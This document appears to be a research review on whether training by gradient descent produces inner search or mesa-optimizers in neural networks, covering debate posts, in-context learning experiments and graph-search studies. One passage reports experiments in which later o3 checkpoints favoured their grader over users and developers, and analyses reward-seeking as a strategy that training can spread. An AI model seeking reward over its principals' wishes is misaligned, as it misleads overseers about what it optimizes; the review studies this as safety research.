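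The smooth curve for f is another simplification, since half a search routine may be useless. Suppose a routine takes 3,000 bits to build, does nothing until it is complete, and then supplies 20 bits in every environment, so that it is worth building if N is above 150. Gradient descent might still never build it, because none of the intermediate steps would reduce the error. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. They expect networks that can express more kinds of computation to be more likely to reach a search, and memory to help by giving a search more time to run.

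### What a search displaces

The formula has no term for the computation that a search uses every time the network runs, although Hubinger and colleagues note that this computation limits x. Vendrov's reply, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, centres on this computation. Human programmers often write the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their time is worth more than the computer's. Vendrov's extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. The code is tiny, but sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Gradient descent instead looks for the best approximate answer from a network whose size and running time the designers have already chosen. A shorter program is therefore an advantage only if it gives better answers, and a search uses capacity that a direct policy could have used.

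The network in Vendrov's example performs 5 billion operations per forward pass. At a million operations per candidate, it can test at most 5,000 candidates, a search of about 12 bits. It could not do the 20-bit search that is optimal in the model for 400 environments, but a brute-force search of 5 bits would take less than 1% of its operations.

The compression argument also requires gradient descent to favour short programs, and Vendrov doubted that it does so strongly enough. One commenter on the post argued that more of the possible weight settings produce simple behaviours, so training from a random starting point is more likely to find one. The reply was that this depends on what counts as a behaviour. If a network is a single square table of numbers, nearly every such table has no description shorter than itself, and the bias towards the exceptions is negligible. On this view, training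 favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which is different from having a short description.

In a small experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), training produced a simple policy first, then replaced it with more complex ones that earned more reward. An agent had to reach a piece of cheese by the shortest path. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left at random, then to head for the top-left region and pass through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Each new policy lost less reward than the one before and had a higher estimated complexity. None of these policies has to compare possible routes, so the experiment leaves open whether training would also produce a search if searching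 earned more reward.

Vendrov allowed some exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcuts for a direct policy to exploit. A search then displaces little of value, so even a weak preference for simplicity could favour it. The argument also doesn't cover controllers or hierarchies of them. Demski distinguishes mesa-search, where the learned program searches, from mesa-control, where it steers towards a goal without necessarily searching. Vendrov's argument makes mesa-search less likely but leaves mesa-control as likely as before. The maze agent that prefers red objects could turn towards whatever looks red, which takes very little computation. Vendrov's intuition was that a searching system fails more badly in new situations than an equally capable controller, but he thought either could be lethal if it was capable enough.

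### Cheaper kinds of search

Wentworth replied to Vendrov that listing actions and checking their consequences is a "wildly inefficient" way to search. He gave two reasons to expect trained networks to use a better search method.

Many heuristics are useful for a wide range of goals. A driver who knows which bridges are open can use that knowledge on any trip across the river. Similarly, a network could store a heuristic once and use it for many different plans. A search can also produce heuristics by solving an easier version of a problem. For example, a planner can ignore the walls of a maze and use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which corridors to try first.

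The other reason is that search is recursive. Solving a problem produces smaller problems, and the same procedure can solve those. A plan with 30 steps and two options at each has about a billion possible versions. If the planner already knows the points a good plan must reach after steps 10 and 20, it can solve three ten-step problems separately. That takes 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 tests instead of a billion, for the same 30 bits of optimization. At a million operations per test, even Vendrov's small network could do this with about 60% of its arithmetic. The saving disappears if the planner picks the wrong points or if the best choice in one part depends on the others. A transformer might also have to learn the same procedure separately in several layers.

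Much of the disagreement was about the word "search". Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, calculates the answer without testing any candidates. Vendrov thought that Wentworth's definition counted this as a search, and found that strange. Another participant worried that the definition covered even lookup tables, but Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Participants also disagreed about existing systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, contains a network that suggests moves. One commenter considered that network the clearest current example of search, while Vendrov expected that it did not search at all. *Searching for Search* argues that the usual examples cover only a small part of the possible search algorithms.

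Wentworth and Vendrov both expect that trained networks will not list and test huge numbers of candidates. Wentworth expects a general problem-solver that works from constraints to subproblems, while Vendrov expects something closer to a large collection of specialized rules. Within one forward pass, a general solver gives better answers when the same kinds of subproblem recur in new combinations, and stored rules give better answers when the same situations recur. A network can also combine the two, using rules for common cases and a short search for the others.

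Vendrov's example of how much rules can achieve is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level. He thought it very unlikely that AlphaStar searches through many possibilities before it acts, but admitted that he had said little about what would replace search in a system as capable as a human. One critic doubted that anything could replace it, and pointed out that people can build steam engines without generations of breeding better steam-engine engineers.

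### The example of evolution

Evolution works by local trial and error, as gradient descent does, and it produced animals that plan. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how an optimizer has to divide its tuning among situations. Natural selection has to prepare a species for every situation it may meet, so the policies it can tune directly, such as those of plants, have to be fairly simple. An animal with a brain can work out what to do in a situation none of its ancestors met.

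The information that evolution can gain through selection is also limited, in a way that biologists can measure. Suppose one organism in a thousand carries a useful mutation. By the time its descendants have taken over, selection has gained about 10 bits of information. In the simplest case, with nothing to limit growth, the population is then about a thousandth of the size it would have reached if every organism had carried the mutation from the start. The geneticist Motoo Kimura described this relationship in 1961. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) found that Kimura's model did not match experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*, but they proved more generally that the information selection gains can never exceed a measure of the growth lost while the population adapts. Because selection requires lost growth for every bit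 it gains, a brain that can acquire information in other ways is valuable.

Evolution differs most from gradient descent in that it works through a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so even one bit for each would take more than 10,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Evolution therefore has to encode rules for how a brain grows and learns, rather than set each connection. Hubinger and colleagues call such a constraint an information funnel, and suggest that it favours compact programs such as optimizers. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it adjusts every weight directly. Vendrov noted that one might arise if developers trained a network across many computers with slow links between them.

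Brains also have more time to plan. A person can think about a plan for an hour and remember the intermediate results, while a forward pass ends after a fixed number of steps. A chain of thought narrows this difference, but at least part of the planning it allows happens in the text rather than inside the network.

People disagree about how much planning contributed to human success. Vendrov gave most of the credit to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations. The critic who discussed steam engines agreed that culture mattered but said individual search can be important too. Evolution shows that a local process can produce planners, at least when it works through a narrow genome and the brains it produces run for a long time. It provides little evidence about how often gradient descent would produce planners without those conditions. Hubinger and colleagues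 offer the comparison only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

### Varied training and general strategies

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe which habits spread during reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. For any fixed trait of a model's outputs, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. For example, if half the outputs have a trait, and an update multiplies their probabilities by 1.2 and the others' by 0.8, the share with the trait rises from 50% to 60%. A trait can spread this way even if the reward doesn't explicitly score it. In tests on a small language model that received hints with its arithmetic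 questions, the equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model's answers.

Selection on outputs could spread an inner search if the search produced answers that scored better. But the model would already have to run such a search sometimes, because this kind of selection can't act on a trait that no output shows. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds something similar for written reasoning. Reinforcement learning first matched problems to reasoning patterns the model had learned in earlier training, which took about 40 steps and raised scores quickly. With harder problems, it then improved those patterns.

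*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how variety in training affects this competition. In each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about how the grader will score it, which the post calls reward-seeking, or relies on skills specific to that task. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and each approach improves with use. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do, adding environments favours it. With enough environments, reward-seeking can become dominant even if the AI very rarely uses it at first.

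In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that more varied training, with total computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments. As an invented example, suppose training consists of 1,000 units of practice. Each unit in one environment counts as a tenth of a unit in every other environment for a general strategy, but only a thousandth for a specific skill. With one environment, both get 1,000 units. If the practice is split evenly across 1,000 environments, the general strategy gets about 101 units in each and the specific skill only about 2. The reasoning behind the split budget is similar, with a search in place of the general strategy.

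A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that its model ignores the extra work reward-seeking takes. If a reward-seeker still needs the specific skills for each task, it has to reason about the grader as well, and training should tend to improve the skills instead. The post also sets aside penalties on long chains of thought. The post's prediction is therefore most likely to hold for general strategies that replace specific skills and take little extra computation.

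Some direct evidence about reward-seeking comes from an experiment that Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The result for o3 may therefore depend on how its developers trained it.

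These studies examine general strategies, so they provide only indirect evidence about inner search. Højmark and colleagues measured whom a model tries to please, not how it decides what to do. A model could please the grader by following a stored rule, without comparing any options, and another could search thoroughly for the best way to do its assigned task without considering the grader. A commenter on *Physics of RL* made a similar point, that a system can plan ahead without treating the reward as something to influence, and vice versa.

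Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained simulated foragers to explore, remember where food was and survive in procedurally generated arenas. The agents had recurrent networks, which gave them memory, but no built-in planner. They still developed systematic exploration, memories of food patches and what the researchers call implicit planning, which the researchers liken to the behaviour of foraging insects and rodents. Varied environments and memory are two of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour mesa-optimizers. But implicit planning of this kind need not involve comparing candidate plans, so it could be what Demski calls mesa-control.

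## Experiments in which networks learn to learn

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates an evolutionary search that succeeds only when the organisms can also search during their lives. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. For each connection, one gene fixes it as present, fixes it as absent, or leaves a switch that the organism can set. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, helps the organism reproduce. In each learning trial, the organism sets its switches at random, and it repeats this until it finds the right combination.

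Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that each generation has 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 trials each. At the start, half of the genes are switches, a quarter are fixed correctly and a quarter are fixed wrongly. A single wrongly fixed gene makes success impossible, and only about three organisms in a thousand start without one. Even so, an organism at the start has roughly one chance in 1,800 of finding the combination during its life, compared with one in a million if all its genes were fixed at random.

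The trials also allow selection to favor partial solutions. An organism with ten switches and no wrong genes needs about 1,000 trials on average, while one with five switches needs 32. Organisms that succeed earlier have more offspring, so replacing a switch with a correct gene is an advantage. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, and Hinton and Nowlan's evolutionary search never solved the problem. Mating made the search harder because it broke up the right combination whenever one appeared.

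The inner search takes up to a million trials per generation. But Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial can help the outer search almost as much as producing a new organism, and a trial is much faster.

Evolution replaces learning only in part. After about 20 generations the wrong genes have gone, and about 45% of the remaining genes are switches. Houghton reports that this share does not appear to change afterwards. Hinton and Nowlan argue that an organism can set a few switches in a few trials, so there is little pressure to fix the last ones. This may not be the full explanation, because 45% of 20 genes is nine switches, which take about 512 trials on average to set. The population may also have lost the correct fixed version of some genes if it descends from a few early successes.

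Hinton and Nowlan supplied the switches and the ability to recognize success, and evolution determined only how many switches to keep, so the simulation does not show evolution producing a learner. They also noted that the effect matters little where the outer search already has a gradual path to the solution. Gradient descent often has such a path, so it may benefit less from an inner search.

### Gradient descent inside one layer

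Language models can improve at a task by using examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that training by gradient descent produces a network that carries out a second, smaller gradient descent on the examples.

Suppose the input contains N examples, each with a list of numbers xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, followed by a new x without an answer. A linear model predicts Wx, where W is a table of weights. Its average squared error on the examples is

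L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the prediction for the new x after one step is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x),

where xᵢ · x is the sum of the products of matching entries.

An attention layer can calculate the same sum. It compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each other token, then adds up the tokens' "values", each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Standard attention rescales these weights to add up to one, but linear attention does not. If the keys are the xᵢ, the query is x and the values are the yᵢ, a linear attention layer outputs the prediction above, apart from the factor η/N.

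Suppose the two examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, the new x is 3, and the step size is 0.2. The matches are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying it by 0.2/2 gives a prediction of 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance. The layer also subtracts its new predictions for the two examples from their answers, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the calculation on these errors and adds 1.5, for a prediction of 4.5.

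The first step takes no more arithmetic than the layer would do anyway, but each further step needs another layer, which increases the serial depth.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out weights that make a layer do this, then checked whether training finds them. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten examples each. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, a layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights performed equally well. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, because they had also learned to correct for the shape of the error curve.

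When each input and its answer arrived as separate tokens, as they would in ordinary text, a two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent. The first layer had to copy each answer next to its input, which left only the second layer for gradient descent.

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers only to predict the next item in sequences generated by simple equations. Unlike the earlier networks, these were not trained on tasks that called for learning from examples. The early layers learned to combine neighbouring items, and later layers used these pairs as examples for a gradient-based learner, which the researchers called a mesa-optimizer.

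The name fits the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, since training produced a process that reduces an error of its own. But having an objective in this sense is very different from having goals. The inner process fits a small model to the numbers in its input. It has no preferences about what happens outside the calculation, and unlike the reasoner in the electricity company's forecasting program, it does not plan how to stay in use. These experiments show that gradient descent can build an inner optimizer when it is a short calculation that suits the network's layers, but they give little evidence about how easily gradient descent could build an agent.

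It is also unclear how far the result extends to large language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and found that examples in the input changed its outputs differently from gradient descent on the same examples. The order of the examples also affected the two methods differently. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to order. (A learner that took the examples one at a time could be sensitive to order too.)

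Shen and colleagues also pointed out that more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query tables are zero, while LLaMA's tables have far fewer zeros. This is weaker evidence, because the construction only requires certain products of the tables to have the right form, and tables with few zeros can have such products. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. *Context Collapse* describes the main rival explanation, in which the model uses the examples to infer the task. According to *Learning without training* (2025), most tests of the gradient-descent hypothesis in standard transformers have used question-and-answer pairs as inputs, which ordinary text rarely resembles.

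### What an exact inner learner costs

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, measured the cost of inner learning directly by designing a language model around it. Each MesaNet layer finds the linear model that best fits all the text so far, instead of taking one gradient step towards it. The designers supplied the method for solving this regression, and training determines which keys and values go into it.

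The layer keeps two running totals, G = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ and H = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and predicts GH⁻¹x. In the two-example calculation, G is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and H is 1 + 4 = 5. The layer would therefore calculate 10/5 = 2 and predict the correct answer, 6, immediately. (The real layer also gives older text less weight and adds a small correction for stability.)

In the language models, each key has 128 numbers, so the layer has to solve 128 equations at once. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution in k steps. With k = 0, the layer is ordinary linear attention with a mechanism for forgetting old text. With more steps, it takes roughly k times as much arithmetic as linear attention.

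The table compares 1-billion-weight models trained on the same 50 billion tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a perplexity of 11 is like guessing among 11 equally likely tokens. Gated DeltaNet is a similar model that takes one error-correcting step per token.

| Model | Relative arithmetic in the layer | Perplexity on held-out text | Average perplexity on six text collections | Recall from the input | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
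|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 1 | 10.99 | 14.03 | 39.6% | 7.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet | about 1 | 10.89 | 13.87 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet, 30 steps | about 30 | 10.83 | 13.79 | 41.8% | 10.1% |

These layers use about 30 times the arithmetic of gated linear attention but lower perplexity by only 1.5%. The gain is larger on unscrambling words, a task the model has to learn from examples. A standard transformer of the same size scored 7.0% on that task but 52.3% on recall, so an exact inner learner does not replace the ability to look back at the original text.

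The measured slowdown is much smaller than a factor of 30. von Oswald and colleagues report that MesaNet's training speed on an H100, a widely used AI chip, is competitive with that of transformers and other recurrent models. When generating text, it is competitive with other linear-attention models and faster than the transformer. There are several reasons for the difference:

- During generation, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so it can do extra arithmetic on data it has already fetched with little delay.
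- During training, the new layer handles many tokens at once through large matrix multiplications, which these chips do very efficiently. The original version worked through the tokens in order and was about ten times slower to train at 400 million weights.
- The rest of the network does no extra work. If linear attention made up 1% of a network's arithmetic (an invented figure), multiplying it by 30 would raise the total by only 29%.

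A transformer does more work per token as the text grows, while MesaNet's work per token depends on the number of steps, k. By a rough count, with 30 steps and keys of 128 numbers, MesaNet's layer needs less arithmetic per token than a standard attention layer once the text exceeds about 2,000 tokens.

Stopping each calculation once its error falls below a set threshold reduces computation further, cutting the average number of steps from 30 to about 9 with no loss of performance. In each layer, one or two of the parallel units need more steps as the text gets longer, while the others need few throughout. Limiting every unit to the same low number of steps therefore harms predictions late in the text. Even with the stopping rule, von Oswald and colleagues consider the extra computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming.

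These figures apply to an inner learner that engineers designed and optimized for the hardware. A standard transformer that developed the same method through training might need a separate layer for each step.

### When memorizing wins

An inner learner may not last if the network can memorize the answers instead. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each input had eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight were of the same class as the unlabelled one, so the network could copy their label. It could also memorize the labels, because each class kept the same label throughout training.

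To find out which method a network used, the researchers replaced the labels in test inputs with 0 and 1 at random, which made memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test first rose and then fell, while performance on the training task kept improving. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before accuracy peaked, but most of the new ones ran for 50 million.

Both methods reach 100% accuracy on the training inputs, and a forward pass takes the same amount of computation with each. Singh and colleagues suggested that memorizing replaces in-context learning because attention never matches images perfectly, so copying leaves a little more error. The two methods also seem to share limited capacity, since in-context learning faded more slowly in networks with wider layers. More classes delayed the decline. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as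 long as the experiments ran, which suggests that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorizing does. The researchers did not test large language models.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler experiment with two-layer transformers, 12,800 classes and only two labelled images per input. By the end of training, the networks used a hybrid method, choosing between the two labels in the input by drawing on their memory of the classes. When the researchers swapped those labels, a network early in training followed the swap, while a fully trained one gave the label it had memorized.

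The two methods use mostly the same parts of the network. The second layer hardly changes during the switch, while the first layer stops linking each label to the image before it. This overlap helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers made memorizing impossible, the networks struggled to learn, but when they were given the second layer of a fully trained hybrid network, they picked up in-context learning quickly. Gradient descent can therefore produce an inner learner as a by-product of building something else, even if it would struggle to produce one directly.

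In-context learning does not always fade. It lasted when one of the labelled images was identical to the image to be classified, which made matching easy. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports synthetic tests in which it had not faded after millions of steps, and handwriting tests in which it weakened but never disappeared. The paper predicts that in-context learning fades only where it ends up less accurate than memorizing.

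*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for when a network switches between memorizing and generalizing. In one of its three set-ups, the network is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. Training uses D urns. A memorizing predictor stores the colour proportions of all D urns and works out which urn the balls probably came from. A generalizing predictor just counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count. With eight possible colours, if three of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a chance of (3 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 22%.

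The memorizing predictor is more accurate on the training urns but takes more bits to describe. With 4,000 urns and eight colours it has to store 32,000 proportions, while the counting rule stays the same length. After N training steps, the formula for the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γN¹⁻ᵅΔL − ln 2 × (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ).

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average error is than the generalizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fitted the other three numbers, α, β and γ, to the behaviour of trained networks.

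Early in training the second term dominates, so the network generalizes. The first term grows with training, and the network eventually memorizes instead. The formula accounts for about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in a regression set-up, and it fits almost as well in the other two. However, it covers only two predictors, and the compressed length of a program may be a poor guide to how hard the program is for a transformer to implement.

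More varied training delays the switch because the memorizing predictor has more to store and a smaller advantage in accuracy. For example, if α is ½ and doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity term and halves ΔL (invented figures), the switch comes 16 times later. The switch may never happen if the two predictors become almost equally accurate.

The compression argument for inner search also assumes that a general method has a shorter description than a list of answers. In these experiments, that advantage mattered less in larger networks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening a network weakened the penalty on complexity and increased memorization, so a larger network may need more varied training for an inner learner to persist.

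## Experiments in which transformers are trained to search

The inner learners described so far fit a rule to examples. Unlike planners, they never have to choose between routes or recover from a wrong turn. To study planning, researchers often train transformers to find a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way links. The prompt lists the links, a start and a goal, and the network has to name the next node on a route from the start to the goal. Researchers can control how many steps ahead the network must look and generate as many new problems as they need.

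Depth-first search is a standard method for such problems. It follows links to new nodes until it reaches the goal or a dead end. At a dead end, it goes back one node at a time until it finds a link it hasn't tried. Suppose A links to B and C, B links only to D, which is a dead end, and C leads through E to the goal, F. A search from A that tries B first goes to B, D, B, A, C, E and F, taking seven moves to find a three-move route.

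### What extra layers allow

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, worked out how large a transformer that writes down each move must be to carry out this search on a graph of N nodes. A one-layer transformer needs a size of order N² even to find a link out of the current node, whereas a two-layer transformer can do the whole search with a size of about N log N. For 1,000 nodes, these sizes are a million and about 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

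"Size" here means the number of attention heads times the width of the network times the bits per number. It measures how much information one layer can deliver to one position in the text, not the number of weights or the running time. Either network may still have to read up to N² links.

The difference arises because the two ends of a link are separate tokens in the prompt. The token for the far end holds no information about where the link starts, so a single layer can't pick out the right token and has to pass on a summary of them all. In the two-layer network, the first layer copies the start of each link next to its end, much as the networks of von Oswald and colleagues copied each answer next to its input. One head in the second layer then gives a score of, say, 2 to every unvisited node that the current node links to. Another head gives a score of 1 to the node the search came from,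 so the network goes back only when the current node has no links to unvisited nodes.

With more layers, the network can also check where a link leads before following it. A network with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead. Two layers prepare the information and one makes the choice, which leaves k − 3 to extend the range. If every node has a list of the nodes it can reach within four steps, each node can add the lists of all the nodes on its own list to cover everything within eight steps. Attention can do this for every node at once, so each of these layers doubles the range.

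The lists start with a range of one step. With eight layers, five doublings extend the range to 32 steps, and the step to the neighbouring node brings the total to 33. With 15 layers, 12 doublings extend it to 4,096 steps, and the same additional step brings the total to 4,097.

The network saves serial depth but needs more width and precision. Like the warehouse program that tries every load at once, it does work that it will mostly not use, because it calculates what can be reached from nodes it may never visit. The lists are stored as counts of paths, which grow so fast that the construction allows more than 600 bits per number for 1,000 nodes and eight layers. Language models typically use 16 or fewer. Only whether a count is zero matters, so a design that needs fewer bits may exist.

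A long range does not guarantee an efficient search either, because the network checks only whether the goal is within range, not which link is the shortest way there. By Ma and Sojoudi's formula, in a graph of 1,000 nodes, even a better method that always picks the closest node within range can take 1,964 moves to reach a goal 34 steps away if its range is 33.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that an idealized form of gradient descent finds the two-layer search, but they made the task much easier by fixing the first layer and training only the weights that determine where the second layer attends. The training data consisted of written-out searches of one simple graph, with the node names shuffled each time, so the network saw every correct move, including the steps back. The trained network can search any graph with the same number of nodes, even one with loops. On 300 random graphs of 16 nodes,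 it handled most situations correctly early in training. Situations involving nodes that link back to the node the search came from took about 500 times as long to learn and were the last it learned.

### Training on answers alone

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers without this help. The network output only the next node on the route, so it had to do all its searching in one forward pass. In random graphs, one or two steps of look-ahead are usually enough, and a network trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. The researchers therefore generated graphs in which every depth of look-ahead was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work.

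After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes, with up to 20 steps of look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi's formula gives only nine steps for six layers, but it describes what one construction achieves and is not an upper limit.

To learn how the network searched, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights and parts of the input, then traced the effects through the layers. The method they found was much the same as the one Ma and Sojoudi later used in their proof. Each node's token stores a set of nodes within reach, and each layer merges these sets. The network often merged smaller sets than it could have, which limited how far it could search. A network trained on depths of up to 12 could also search to depths of 13 and 14, but no deeper.

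For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starting points, on 236 million examples each. The share that learned the task fell steeply, almost to zero, as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger networks reached a plateau sooner but showed no clear advantage in getting past it.

Writing out the search helped only partly. Three layers were enough for a transformer to learn the next move of a depth-first search at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Writing out the search therefore doesn't fully explain Ma and Sojoudi's result, which also relied on the fixed first layer and the single graph shape.

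### Easy problems as stepping stones

More recent work suggests that transformers learn to search much more easily when they can start with shallow problems. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each network on problems of a single depth, so it could not start with shallower ones. They used star graphs, in which several equally long branches lead out from a centre, and the network has to name the first node of the branch that ends at the goal. A network that traces the branch only most of the way back from the goal still has to guess the first node, so partial tracing does not improve its accuracy.

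An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, and adding layers, width or attention heads did not help. Eight layers are enough for 33 steps in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, although the comparison is rough because that network uses far more precise numbers. The trained network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than chance. It then either jumped to perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms faced the same difficulty when they could not learn.

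The mixture of depths used by Saparov and colleagues avoids this problem because each extra step of look-ahead only repeats a calculation the network has already learned. However, problems that are too deep can do harm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell whether two nodes are connected. In their simplified transformer, two nodes can exchange information if their sets of reachable nodes overlap, so each layer triples the range and L layers cover distances of up to 3ᴸ.

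A standard two-layer network trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on similar graphs. It got almost nothing right on two separate chains of ten nodes each, although no distance in them exceeds the network's range of 3², or nine. Ye and colleagues proved that training on graphs with distances beyond this range pushes a simplified model towards the shortcut of predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many links. When they removed those graphs from the training data, the standard network learned a method that also worked on the chains. The network failed at distances it had not been trained on when all the training graphs were too easy.

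Reinforcement learning can teach a transformer to search without written examples, but it too seems to need easy problems. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that explores a hidden tree and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. They proved that training on trees one level deep teaches it to come back from dead ends and not to repeat itself. Training on trees two levels deep then teaches it to go back further once it has tried every branch below a node. After that, it can search deeper trees. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for a network that writes out its path and is rewarded only for the final answer. For that network, learning becomes infeasible if the training data contain almost no easy examples.

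### Changing what the network predicts

Ordinary training on whole routes has another weakness. The network predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes, and every node on a branch of a star graph has only one onward link. The network can therefore predict every node after the first without using the goal, but it has to guess the first.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with training a network to predict several future tokens at once. On star graphs with two branches, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. The advantage was smaller but still present in most tests on trees that branch at every step, where the network can't simply follow the only link. On a logic task that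 required finding true-or-false values to satisfy a formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the network predicted seven tokens. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference using a two-layer network and a small star graph with two branches. The extra prediction is the goal, which the prompt gives just before the start. The output that makes this prediction reads directly from the first layer, so that layer soon learns to attend to the preceding token. In the list of links, this connects each node with the one before it. The second layer then finds the goal in the list and reads off the node that leads to it, so the network works backwards from the goal. In ordinary training, the first layer gets feedback only through an untrained second layer that averages over everything, and this feedback pushes the first layer away from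 the useful pattern.

Training a network to predict several tokens takes little extra computation. The network needs one more output head (a table of weights that turns its final state into a prediction) for each extra token. When it answers, it uses only the first head, so the search takes no more computation than an ordinary forward pass. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that predicting several tokens failed on some of the star graphs they tried, but training a network to predict its own next internal state solved them all.

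Latent look-ahead, which Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Thinking into the Future*, uses far more computation. Before it writes a token, the network feeds its internal state back in as input a set number of times. During training, it learns to predict one upcoming token from each of these states. The states can also change one another, so a conflict in a later square of a Sudoku can change the digit the network chooses for an earlier one.

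On standard 9 × 9 Sudokus, this raised accuracy from about 15% to 35% (12.5% to 35.5% in the detailed results). It took 70 extra passes through the network, one after another, and training has to run them too. The 4 × 4 results help to separate the effect of the training target from that of extra depth:

| Network | Layers run in sequence | Accuracy on 4 × 4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 layers | 2 | 78% |
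| Ordinary, 32 layers | 32 | 80% |
| 2 layers with blank "pause" tokens | 2 | 86% |
| Latent look-ahead, 15 passes | about 30 | 89% |
| Latent look-ahead, 19 extra tokens | about 40 | 93.5% |

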